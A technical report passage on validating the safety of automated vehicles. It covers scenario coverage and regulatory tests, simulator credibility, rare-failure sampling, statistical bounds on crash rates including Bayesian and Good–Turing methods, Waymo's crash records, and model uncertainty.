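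All these measures are limited because somebody has to list what there is to cover. If a system passes all 500 scenarios in a catalogue, its coverage is 100% whether the road holds 510 kinds of event or 5,000. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020), a set of slides on the emerging UN rules, records the expectation that a system with sufficient coverage of known scenarios would also react effectively in unknown ones. This is plausible for unknown scenarios that resemble known ones, but much less so for a trained model facing an object unlike anything in its data, such as the ladder in *DriveOSS*.

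Testers can look for hazardous scenarios missing from the catalogue by randomly varying known ones within realistic limits, as ISO 34502 recommends. This works best for finding scenarios similar to those already known. To estimate how much the catalogue still misses, testers need separate statistics on how often new kinds of event turn up.

### Judging the results

A test also needs a criterion, and some rules don't provide one. Op den Camp and de Gelder sort the requirements of UN Regulation 157 into three types. A specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, gives each test a clear pass or fail criterion. For a general requirement, such as avoiding foreseeable and preventable collisions, the maker first has to argue which collisions qualify. A soft requirement, such as keeping a stable position in the lane so as not to confuse others, has no metric, so the maker describes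 how the system behaves and the authority checks reports and samples.

Under the European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. A criterion can also depend on the system under test. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in eight positions, for example behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp, and the car must stop before reaching it. The maker specifies this object, which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to. The test therefore cannot reveal that the car overlooks a smaller child. The authority can ask for additional scenarios, and one with a smaller object would be sensible.

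### What simulation, tracks and roads contribute

The UN's *multi-pillar method* combines virtual, track and real-world testing with an audit and monitoring in service. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the UN's vehicle forum, published the method in its *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022). The global regulation of June 2026 requires combining the three kinds of testing, according to the summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

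| Pillar | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual testing | Responses in very many variants, including dangerous ones | Effects that the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Track testing | How the real car, with its sensors and brakes, handles a few repeatable events | How often failures occur in traffic |
| Real-world testing | Responses to people and objects that nobody scripted | Repeatable results, or the rate of rare crashes |
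| Audit | Whether the maker's processes and tools are sound | How the car actually behaves |
| In-service monitoring | Failures and new scenarios after release | Safety before release |

The EU's track tests show how specific the second pillar is. On urban and rural roads, at up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, the vehicle must reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. In another test, a stationary obstacle becomes visible only when the vehicle ahead swerves around it. The vehicle must also not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Without this requirement, a maker could improve its collision results by making the car brake for everything.

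Tests that the authority runs or requests are a check on the maker's own tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to explain the UN Regulation's provisions on these confirmatory tests, says the assessor may choose scenarios in light of the system's design and the maker's safety claims. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a rival proposal, says the tests are meant to verify that the maker's testing is accurate, and would have assessors request extra evidence under agreed protocols. Agreed protocols make results easier to compare, but the maker has less chance to tune its system to the tests if the assessor chooses the scenarios' parameter values late.

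### Finding rare failures faster

Most simulated cut-ins, like most real ones, end uneventfully. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous variants more frequent in the tests and then corrects for it. Let f(x) be the frequency of variant x in traffic and q(x) its frequency in the tests. After N runs, the estimated failure probability is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ended in failure and 0 if it did not. The ratio f/q is the run's weight.

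Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is very close, and the system fails in 20% of these and in no others. The true failure probability is 2 in 100,000. A tester who samples 10,000 cut-ins at their natural frequency will probably see no failure. If the tester instead makes half of 1,000 runs very close cut-ins, about 100 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, again 2 in 100,000. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Sampling at the natural frequency would need about 5.6 million runs for the same precision.

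The result can then be compared with the EU's indicative safety target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If the vehicle meets two cut-ins an hour and one in 1,000 of the resulting collisions is fatal, this scenario alone accounts for 40% of the deaths the target allows.

The method fails if the tester concentrates the runs on the wrong cases. Suppose the system also fails whenever a towed vehicle cuts in, which happens once in 50,000 cut-ins. This doubles the true failure probability, but the 1,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of including such a case. In the other 99% of test campaigns, the maker would report the old figure with the same small error margin. If a towed vehicle did appear, that single run would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate a hundredfold. An assessor can ask for the largest weights in the sample and for a separate set of runs drawn at natural frequencies.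 Neither check corrects an error in f. If very close cut-ins are three times as common as the maker assumed, failures are also three times as common.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable way to make a system fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance, and researchers later applied it to cars. An adversary program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the sensor readings. It scores well if the run ends in a collision and loses points for every improbable disturbance. For example, three successive missed detections with a probability of 1% each have a joint probability of one in a million. If a pedestrian breaking into a run has a probability of one in 10,000 and causes the same collision, the adversary scores higher by making the pedestrian run. The method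 finds a failure for engineers to repair, but it doesn't estimate the overall failure rate.

A third approach trains the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used real driving data to train simulated cars to choose dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They removed uneventful stretches from the training so that the program learned from the few critical ones. They then drove a real automated car among these virtual cars on a highway track and an urban track. Because they weighted the results as in importance sampling, they could still estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. The evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. This speed-up applies to testing how the car responds to traffic, but the experiment did not show whether its sensors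 would have detected real cars, because virtual cars reflect no light or laser pulses.

### Generated test worlds

Older simulators often give the driving software a list of objects and their positions. In *end-to-end* systems, a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, so the simulator has to produce images instead. Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN working group examine these systems, because their decisions are hard to inspect and their behaviour can be hard to reproduce (meeting papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

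One option is to replay recorded images to the system, which the EU rules call *open-loop* testing. The recording does not respond to the system's actions, so if the system brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the images no longer match its position and the car behind may drive through it. In *closed-loop* testing, the simulated surroundings do respond.

*Generative world models* allow closed-loop tests with realistic images. They learn from large amounts of video and driving data to generate the sensor readings that would follow a given steering or braking action. In February 2026 Waymo presented one based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model generates matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can change a scene with text instructions, for example to add a tornado or an elephant, which Waymo's cars may never have encountered. Two months earlier,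 Wayve, a British developer of end-to-end driving systems, had announced GAIA-3 for similar purposes. GAIA-3 can rerun a recorded scene with the test car on a different path.

Such models let a maker test for rare objects without waiting to encounter them. Earlier simulators could do this only after artists had built each object by hand. The models do not provide the event frequencies needed to estimate risk, because an event that is easy to generate may be common or extremely rare on the road. They can also have the same gaps as the system under test if both learned from the same fleet's data. A generated flood may look convincing but have the wrong reflections or depth, so the system may pass or fail for the wrong reason. One useful check is to recreate recorded drives in the generated world and compare when the system detects each object and starts to brake in the two versions.

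### Showing that a simulator is credible

Under the EU rules, a maker that relies on simulation must show that the simulator can be trusted. *Verification* checks that the software correctly implements its own models, for example by estimating rounding errors and looking for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. *Validation* checks that the results match the real world closely enough for the intended use. The maker runs the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, compares measures such as speed, detection rate or the moment of braking, and checks that the differences fall within a tolerance it has justified. It must then trace how errors in inputs, parameters and modelling assumptions affect the result, and add safety margins where the uncertainty requires them.

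Suppose engineers test a car's braking for a stationary target ten times on a track and reproduce each run in a simulator. On average, the simulated car stops 0.6 m further from the target than the real one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 m. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin that covers 95% of future errors with 95% confidence is 0.6 m plus 2.9 standard deviations, or about 1.8 m. The factor of 2.9 is this large because there were only ten runs. A simulated stop 1.5 m short of a pedestrian falls within this margin, so it does not yet count as a pass.

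This margin holds only for conditions like those on the track. Ten runs on a dry afternoon provide little evidence about wet leaves at night. The EU text requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way outside them. This is hard to prove, and it repeats the catalogue problem for the scenarios used to validate the simulator. A table comparing the validated conditions with those in which the maker used the simulator quickly shows where the maker extrapolated.

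The maker must also keep every simulator version that produced evidence for approval, and must be able to repeat a run exactly even if the model contains random elements. For a generative world model, that means storing the random seed along with the version. The authority examines the documents and may run its own physical tests, but it may not substitute its own judgement of the simulation team's competence for the maker's.

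The UN rules also require test environments to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News. An amendment in the final text, recorded by UNECE, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each chain of simulation tools. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by the simulator company rFpro, reports that the draft also required them to document numerical errors and explain discrepancies between simulated and real results. An annex to the UNECE regulation on driver assistance systems already contains similar credibility principles. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the working group with a list of testing provisions that still need work.

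### A sensor model that is too clean

An unsafe system can pass in a simulator that reproduces the car's braking perfectly if the simulated sensors detect objects better than real ones do. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h approaches a pedestrian standing on an unlit road. Its camera takes ten images a second and can first detect the pedestrian at 60 m. To avoid braking for false alarms, the software waits for three detections in a row. The car then needs 28 m to stop, so it must get those three detections within 20 images.

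| Sensor model | Detections per image | Approaches that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | None |
| Random, independent misses | 90% | About 1 in 90,000 |
| Misses persist throughout an approach | 90% on average | 1 in 10 |

In the last row, the camera detects nine pedestrians out of ten in every image it takes of them, but misses the tenth, who is wearing dark clothes against a dark hedge, until it is too late. This is closer to how trained models fail, because successive images look alike and the same weakness affects all of them. The simple noise model in the second row has the right average detection rate but understates the collision risk by a factor of 9,000.

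The EU rules suggest detection rate as one of the validation measures, and a maker who checked only that would accept the second model. Comparing how long misses last in simulation and in track recordings would expose the error. A few night-time approaches to a dark-clothed dummy on a track would also expose it, provided that the testers choose clothes and a background that make the dummy hard for the camera to detect.

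## Bounding the failure rate, including from situations not yet seen

Scenario tests show how a system handles situations that somebody has described. To estimate how often it will fail in traffic, a maker also needs statistics from driving, where situations arise as often as they naturally do. The estimate is usually an *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the evidence at a stated confidence level.

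### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system causes a certain kind of event, such as a fatal crash, at an average rate of λ per kilometre, and one event does not make another more likely. The probability of driving n kilometres without any such event is e^(−λn). At one event per million kilometres, this is 37% for one million kilometres and 5% for three million. To find the 95% bound, set the probability to 5% and solve for the rate:

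e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

With no events in n kilometres, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n per kilometre. The numerator rises from 3.0 to 4.7 with one event, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in the bound means a clean record this long would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were above the bound. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the system is safe enough.

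The best-known use of the formula is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show, before release, that the cars are safe in terms of deaths and injuries.

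Showing that a system meets the EU's indicative rate of one death in ten million hours requires 30 million hours of driving without a death. The 1,500 shuttles a year that the small-series scheme allows, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to drive that many hours. The system would also have to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of completing the 30 million hours without a death, while one that is ten times better has a 74% chance.

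### What breaks the assumptions

The bound rests on four assumptions: a constant rate, independent events, unchanged software and representative exposure.

Crash rates differ between day and night and between summer and winter. The formula still bounds the average rate over the conditions the cars drove in, but that average may not hold next year. If only 5% of the test kilometres were at night, the bound for night driving alone is 3/(0.05n), or 60/n, which is twenty times the overall bound.

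Events in a fleet with shared software are not independent either. For example, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix. If each underlying cause leads to two crashes on average before someone intervenes, a clean record bounds the rate of causes at 3/n but the rate of crashes only at 6/n. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous one failed.

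Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, names software updates and changes in the environment among the threats to any argument based on mileage. Updates may come weekly, and each could invalidate earlier experience. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to shorten road tests, also warns that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can significantly shift its behaviour.

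Test driving is unrepresentative if the cars mostly drive easy routes or roads the developers know well. An assessor can compare the shares of driving at night, in rain and through busy junctions in the test record with those expected in service.

A human supervisor also makes the failure rate harder to estimate, because an intervention may prevent a crash that should count towards it. The maker then has to reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention. Counting interventions is not a substitute for this, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a downward trend in interventions is useful for planning but does not justify a safety claim.

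### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound leaves out what the maker knew before testing, whereas Bayesian inference includes it. The assessor states a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results to obtain a *posterior*. But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for a new driving system, and when the data contain few or no failures, the posterior depends heavily on the prior.

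*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to automated vehicles, the assessor states only:

- an engineering goal ε, the failure rate the developers tried to achieve, and the confidence θ that the system achieves it
- a lower limit that no vehicle can beat, for example because a tyre can burst at speed

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim that the failure rate is at most p. With no failures, this worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean hours, the confidence is

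θ·e^(−εn) / [θ·e^(−εn) + (1−θ)·e^(−pn)]

Take the EU's indicative rate as the claim, so p is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, and suppose the developers aimed for a system 100 times better, so ε is 10⁻⁹. The hours needed for 95% confidence depend on how strongly the assessor already believes that they succeeded:

| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Hours without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million |
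| 50% | 30 million |
| 80% | 16 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 95% | None |

If the initial confidence that the system meets the goal is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. A system with a failure rate just above the claimed one would have a 47% chance of going 7.5 million hours without a death, while one that meets the goal would almost certainly do so. A record without deaths over those hours therefore roughly doubles the odds, which is enough. The 1,500 shuttles would need 1.4 years to collect this evidence, instead of five and a half.

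For Kalra and Paddock's case, Zhao and colleagues calculate a requirement of 69 million miles, instead of 275 million, if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

The last row of the table shows the method's main weakness, which is that an assessor who is 95% confident beforehand needs no road evidence. The argument therefore depends largely on where that confidence came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on safety subsystems simple enough to verify by conventional means, such as a monitor that brings the car to a stop, and on how similar systems with similar verification have performed. If the confidence comes mainly from the developers' opinion of their own neural network, the assessor should treat the reduction in required mileage as unsupported.

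The saving also disappears once somebody dies. Suppose one death occurs in the 7.5 million hours, and the best rate any vehicle could achieve is one death in a trillion hours. Under the worst prior, a system meeting the goal would now hardly ever cause a death, so the confidence falls from 95% to about 0.02%. In an example with 43 deaths from Zhao and colleagues, the method requires 79 billion miles where classical statistics requires 5 billion. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim of a rate below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

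Even a deliberately pessimistic analysis can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions if the data are poor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, and the problem can arise when the log records that it failed but not in which way. They also point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary.

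Developers can use such bounds without first driving for years by releasing the system in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues in which the size of each stage depends on a conservative forecast of failure-free operation over a limited future period. Developers first expose the public to a small fleet, and expand it only if its record justifies doing so.

### Estimating the share of the unseen

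A failure-free driving record covers unforeseen situations in principle, because the cars meet them as often as they naturally occur. But it does not show how much of the remaining risk comes from situations the developers have never encountered. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate what share of the animals in a forest belong to species they have not yet caught.

Their standard tool is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Good published in 1953, based on an idea he credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the *missing mass*, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) defines as the total probability of all types not yet observed. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If many types have been seen only once, many others have probably not been seen yet.

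Suppose that in one million kilometres, a test fleet records 2,000 unusual events, such as an object its software could not classify or a manoeuvre its planner did not predict. Engineers sort these events into types.

| Times a type occurred | Types | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 60 | 60 |
| Twice | 25 | 50 |
| 3 to 9 times | 40 | 210 |
| 10 times or more | 35 | 1,680 |
| Total | 160 | 2,000 |

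The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is 60/2,000, or about 3%. Unusual events occur every 500 km, so a new type appears roughly every 17,000 km.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the true distribution. For 2,000 events, that means a typical error of up to 1.8 percentage points. A common large-sample approximation, which also uses the number of types seen twice, gives a smaller error for these counts and a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%.

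*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine learning systems by counting states that occurred too rarely in the data to support reliable performance, as well as those that never occurred. In the example, types seen once or never have an estimated combined probability of 5.5%, from (60 + 2 × 25)/2,000. A developer with one recording of a horse-drawn carriage has little to train or test on.

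To turn the estimated rate of new event types into a crash rate, the maker also needs to know how often a first encounter with a new type causes harm. The fleet has met 160 types so far. If none of these first encounters ended in an injury, the zero-failure bound for harm per first encounter is 3/160, or 1.9%. With a new type every 17,000 km, this allows one injury crash every 900,000 km, which is far too weak a bound to support release. The true rate may be much lower, but the maker cannot show that from these data.

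The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type of event. It drops to zero if they put all 60 single events into a category called "other", and rises to 100% if they treat every event as unique. An assessor can check the categories by asking a second team to sort a sample without seeing them. Repeated encounters with the same obstacle should count once, because the method assumes independent observations.

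A prediction that can be tested is more convincing than a single estimate. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) recounts how the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies and found 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Good and Toulmin's formula alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − …), which gives about 75 new species for an equal period of further trapping. A maker can similarly predict how many new types of situation its vehicles will encounter in the next million kilometres, and an assessor can compare the prediction with the number they do encounter.

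### Koopman's heavy tail

In a talk, Philip Koopman (2018) argued that finding and fixing surprises may never make a system safe. He compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion test miles, the developers have seen each kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion test miles reveal only 1% of them, and fixing those increases the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

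The developers see about 1,000 surprises in both worlds, so they could not work out which world they are in from the failure count alone. They could do so from the Good–Turing estimate, which is close to zero in the first world and about 99% in the second, where nearly every surprise has occurred only once.

The shape of the tail is still an empirical question, and Koopman's slide about the real world puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The calculation also assumes that each repair removes one kind of surprise. A change that makes the car slow down for any solid object it cannot classify could remove thousands at once, whereas retraining on a picture of one unusual trailer might remove only that trailer. The useful evidence is therefore the rate of new surprises per kilometre, and whether it falls after repairs. If the developers close every reported case but new types keep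 appearing at the same rate, they are probably in something like the second world.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that vehicles also need to detect when they encounter a surprise, so that they can stay safe even if they have not seen it before. In the more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of the problem but wants more serious attention to how well it works.

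### Extrapolating from near-misses

Near-misses are much more common than crashes, so engineers would like to use them to estimate the crash rate. *Extreme value theory* is a branch of statistics for values beyond most of the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

For vehicles, engineers choose a measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision in each encounter, and keep only encounters below a threshold. Under broad conditions, the amounts by which values pass a high threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. The probability that an encounter goes more than y seconds past the threshold is then

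(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is a scale and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. Engineers estimate both from the near-misses and extend the curve to the point of collision.

Suppose a fleet has 200 encounters with less than one second to collision in a million kilometres, none of them a crash. A crash lies one second past the threshold. Three invented fits give these results:

| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Estimated crash rate |
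|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.165 s | One per 56 million km |
| 0 (exponential) | 0.150 s | One per 3.9 million km |
| 0.1 | 0.135 s | One per 1.3 million km |

With 200 near-misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data can hardly distinguish the three curves, even though their crash rates differ by a factor of more than 40. More near-misses narrow the range, but the extrapolation still goes beyond anything the fleet has recorded.

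Crashes may also have different causes from near-misses. A car that brakes late but reliably has many close encounters and few crashes. If a car fails to detect pedestrians in dark clothes, it may have no close encounters on record until it hits someone, especially if the engineers use the car's own perception to find near-misses. An assessor should ask whether an independent sensor or a human reviewer identified the near-misses, and whether the estimate changes much when the threshold for a near-miss changes.

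Some evidence suggests that fitted tails can reproduce known crash rates. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) uses a different curve, a shifted power law, to model variations in human and automated driving. Simulations based on it gave crash rates per million miles consistent with empirical statistics. This supports the method for traffic with a known crash record. A maker with a new system has to extrapolate because it has no such record, so it cannot check its curve this way.

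### Carrying a rate to another city

When a fleet moves to a new city, the mix of driving conditions changes. If the maker has a separate bound for each context, it can weight each bound by the new city's exposure to that context and add the results. The following numbers, again invented, describe 20 million km in city A with six injury crashes.

| Context | Distance in A | Crashes | Upper bound per million km | Share in A | Share in B |
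|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 14 million km | 4 | 0.78 | 70% | 45% |
| Dry, dark | 5 million km | 2 | 1.55 | 25% | 25% |
| Rain | 1 million km | 0 | 4.09 | 5% | 30% |

Each bound has 98.3% confidence, so that all three hold together with at least 95%. For city B, the weighted sum is

0.45 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 1.55 + 0.30 × 4.09 ≈ 2.0 crashes per million km

The same calculation gives a bound of 1.1 for city A. City B's bound is higher because almost a third of its driving is in rain, and the fleet's one million crash-free kilometres in rain are little evidence. Three million more crash-free kilometres in rain would bring city B's bound down to about 1.0. The simple average would have suggested that city B has the lower crash rate, because the fleet had no crashes in rain and giving rain more weight lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 0.23.

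If it snows in city B and the cars have never driven in snow, the data give no upper bound on the failure rate in snow. They therefore give none on the total rate, even if only 2% of driving is in snow. The maker can exclude snow from the operating domain, provided that the cars can recognise it, or collect evidence by driving in snow under supervision. To show that snow contributes less than 0.2 crashes per million km to the total, it would need more than 400,000 crash-free kilometres in snow. Treating snow as similar to rain assumes that the system behaves similarly in both, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

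Contexts that look the same in the table can also differ. "Dry, dark" may mean lit avenues in one city and unlit lanes in the other. The maker can split the context further, but each part then has fewer kilometres and so a weaker bound.

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor reuse old mileage when the new place is probably no more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 69 million fatality-free miles in city A and the same claim as before. If the assessor is certain that city B is no worse, the maker needs no further driving. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in B, and at 80%, about 170 million. The 80% figure is higher than city A's requirement because the assessor's strong prior belief that the cars met their goal applied only to city A. For city B, the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

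Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to a change from winter to summer in one city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are adverse compared with 14% in winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. Added to 200 summer scenarios, those 1,000 winter scenarios raise the confidence from 84% to 90%. Further winter scenarios add less and less, so a maker cannot make up for missing local evidence just by adding more old evidence.

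### What the driverless crash records can bound

Waymo's safety hub is the largest public record of driverless operation, covering 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers on surface streets in the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure for crashes with any injury because an estimated 32% of them go unreported.

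The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates, and they don't account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
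| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| A serious injury or death | about 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

Earlier studies are consistent with this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2025 paper by Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, in which collisions between vehicles at intersections fell most. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems. Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports, but the insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

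The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent check in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. Allowing only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

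The largest uncertainty in that study is probably the judgement about which crashes were reportable. If the researchers had classified 50% more crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 53%. On the other hand, many human drivers do not report crashes that they should, which makes the human rate look too low. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the San Francisco result. Teoh and colleagues consider their method unsustainable as fleets grow, because it requires reading each crash description.

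Waymo's comparison depends on its benchmark too. Without the correction for unreported injury crashes, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day and excludes freeways, where Waymo recently had difficulties with construction zones. None of the cities gets much snow. These choices affect the size of the reduction, but only a very large combined error would reverse the result for injury crashes.

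A more basic objection is that the benchmark is the average human driver, while the UN rules specify a competent and careful one. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in its collision tests, but says it cannot turn this into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, and that a good overall rate can hide negligent driving or risk shifted onto particular groups. Waymo's figures show large reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so they show no sign of such a shift at this level of detail.

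Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. Its 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Even if none of the roughly three most serious crashes was fatal, the zero-failure bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the national rate for human drivers in 2013. If all three were fatal, the bound would be 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The record is also too short to demonstrate the EU's indicative rate, which requires 30 million hours. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, 271 million miles take about 18 million hours.

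This record also provides little information about other makers. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company in the study published its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA, but a mix cannot show how often crashes happen. Another contributor to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion compares the situation with aviation, where authorities know in retrospect that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but have to decide at certification whether a new type will be an exception.

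Even for Waymo, the totals combine many software releases. Suppose one release drives 3 million miles a week for four weeks. Over those 12 million miles, human drivers would have about 45 crashes with an injury, so a release that has eight is clearly better. But human drivers would have only 2.5 crashes with a serious injury or death. If the release has none, the upper bound on its rate is 0.25 per million miles, still above the human rate of 0.21. A month of driving can therefore confirm that a release causes fewer injury crashes, but for the most serious crashes the maker has to rely on miles driven by earlier software.

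## Measuring model uncertainty and falling back in unfamiliar conditions

A car needs to measure its own uncertainty while it drives, and to have a safe fallback for when that uncertainty becomes too high. A crash rate averaged over millions of kilometres cannot show whether the road ahead is unlike anything in the car's training data. The uncertainty measure can miss the unfamiliar situations it is meant to detect, and stopping, the usual fallback, is sometimes dangerous.

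### Noise, missing knowledge and the confidence score

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the input, such as when rain scatters a laser beam or when a jogger and a slow cyclist look alike at dusk. More training data does not remove it, though a better sensor might. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, because the training data contained few or no cases like the present one. Adding such cases reduces it.

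A classifier gives a confidence score with each answer, but the score measures neither kind reliably. Take an invented classifier that tells cyclists from pedestrians by speed alone. Nothing in its training data moved faster than 7 m/s, and from these data it learned the formula

confidence in "cyclist" = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 3)))

where x is the measured speed in m/s.

| Object | Measured speed | Confidence in "cyclist" | Correct probability |
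|---|---|---|---|
| Jogger or slow cyclist, good sensor | 3 m/s | 50% | 50% |
| Person in heavy rain, typical speed error 1.5 m/s | 4 m/s | 88% | About 72% |
| Barrel rolling downhill | 12 m/s | Over 99.9999% | 0% |

In the first row, the score correctly reflects that the two classes overlap at this speed. In the second row, it is too high because the formula treats the noisy reading as exact. The 72% assumes that all true speeds were equally likely beforehand. The barrel gets the highest confidence, although the classifier has no data on anything so fast, because the formula extends the same curve to higher speeds and allows only two classes. Larger classifiers also have a limited set of labels. The models in *DriveOSS*, for example, had no label for a ladder.

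### Calibration, ensembles and Bayesian approximations

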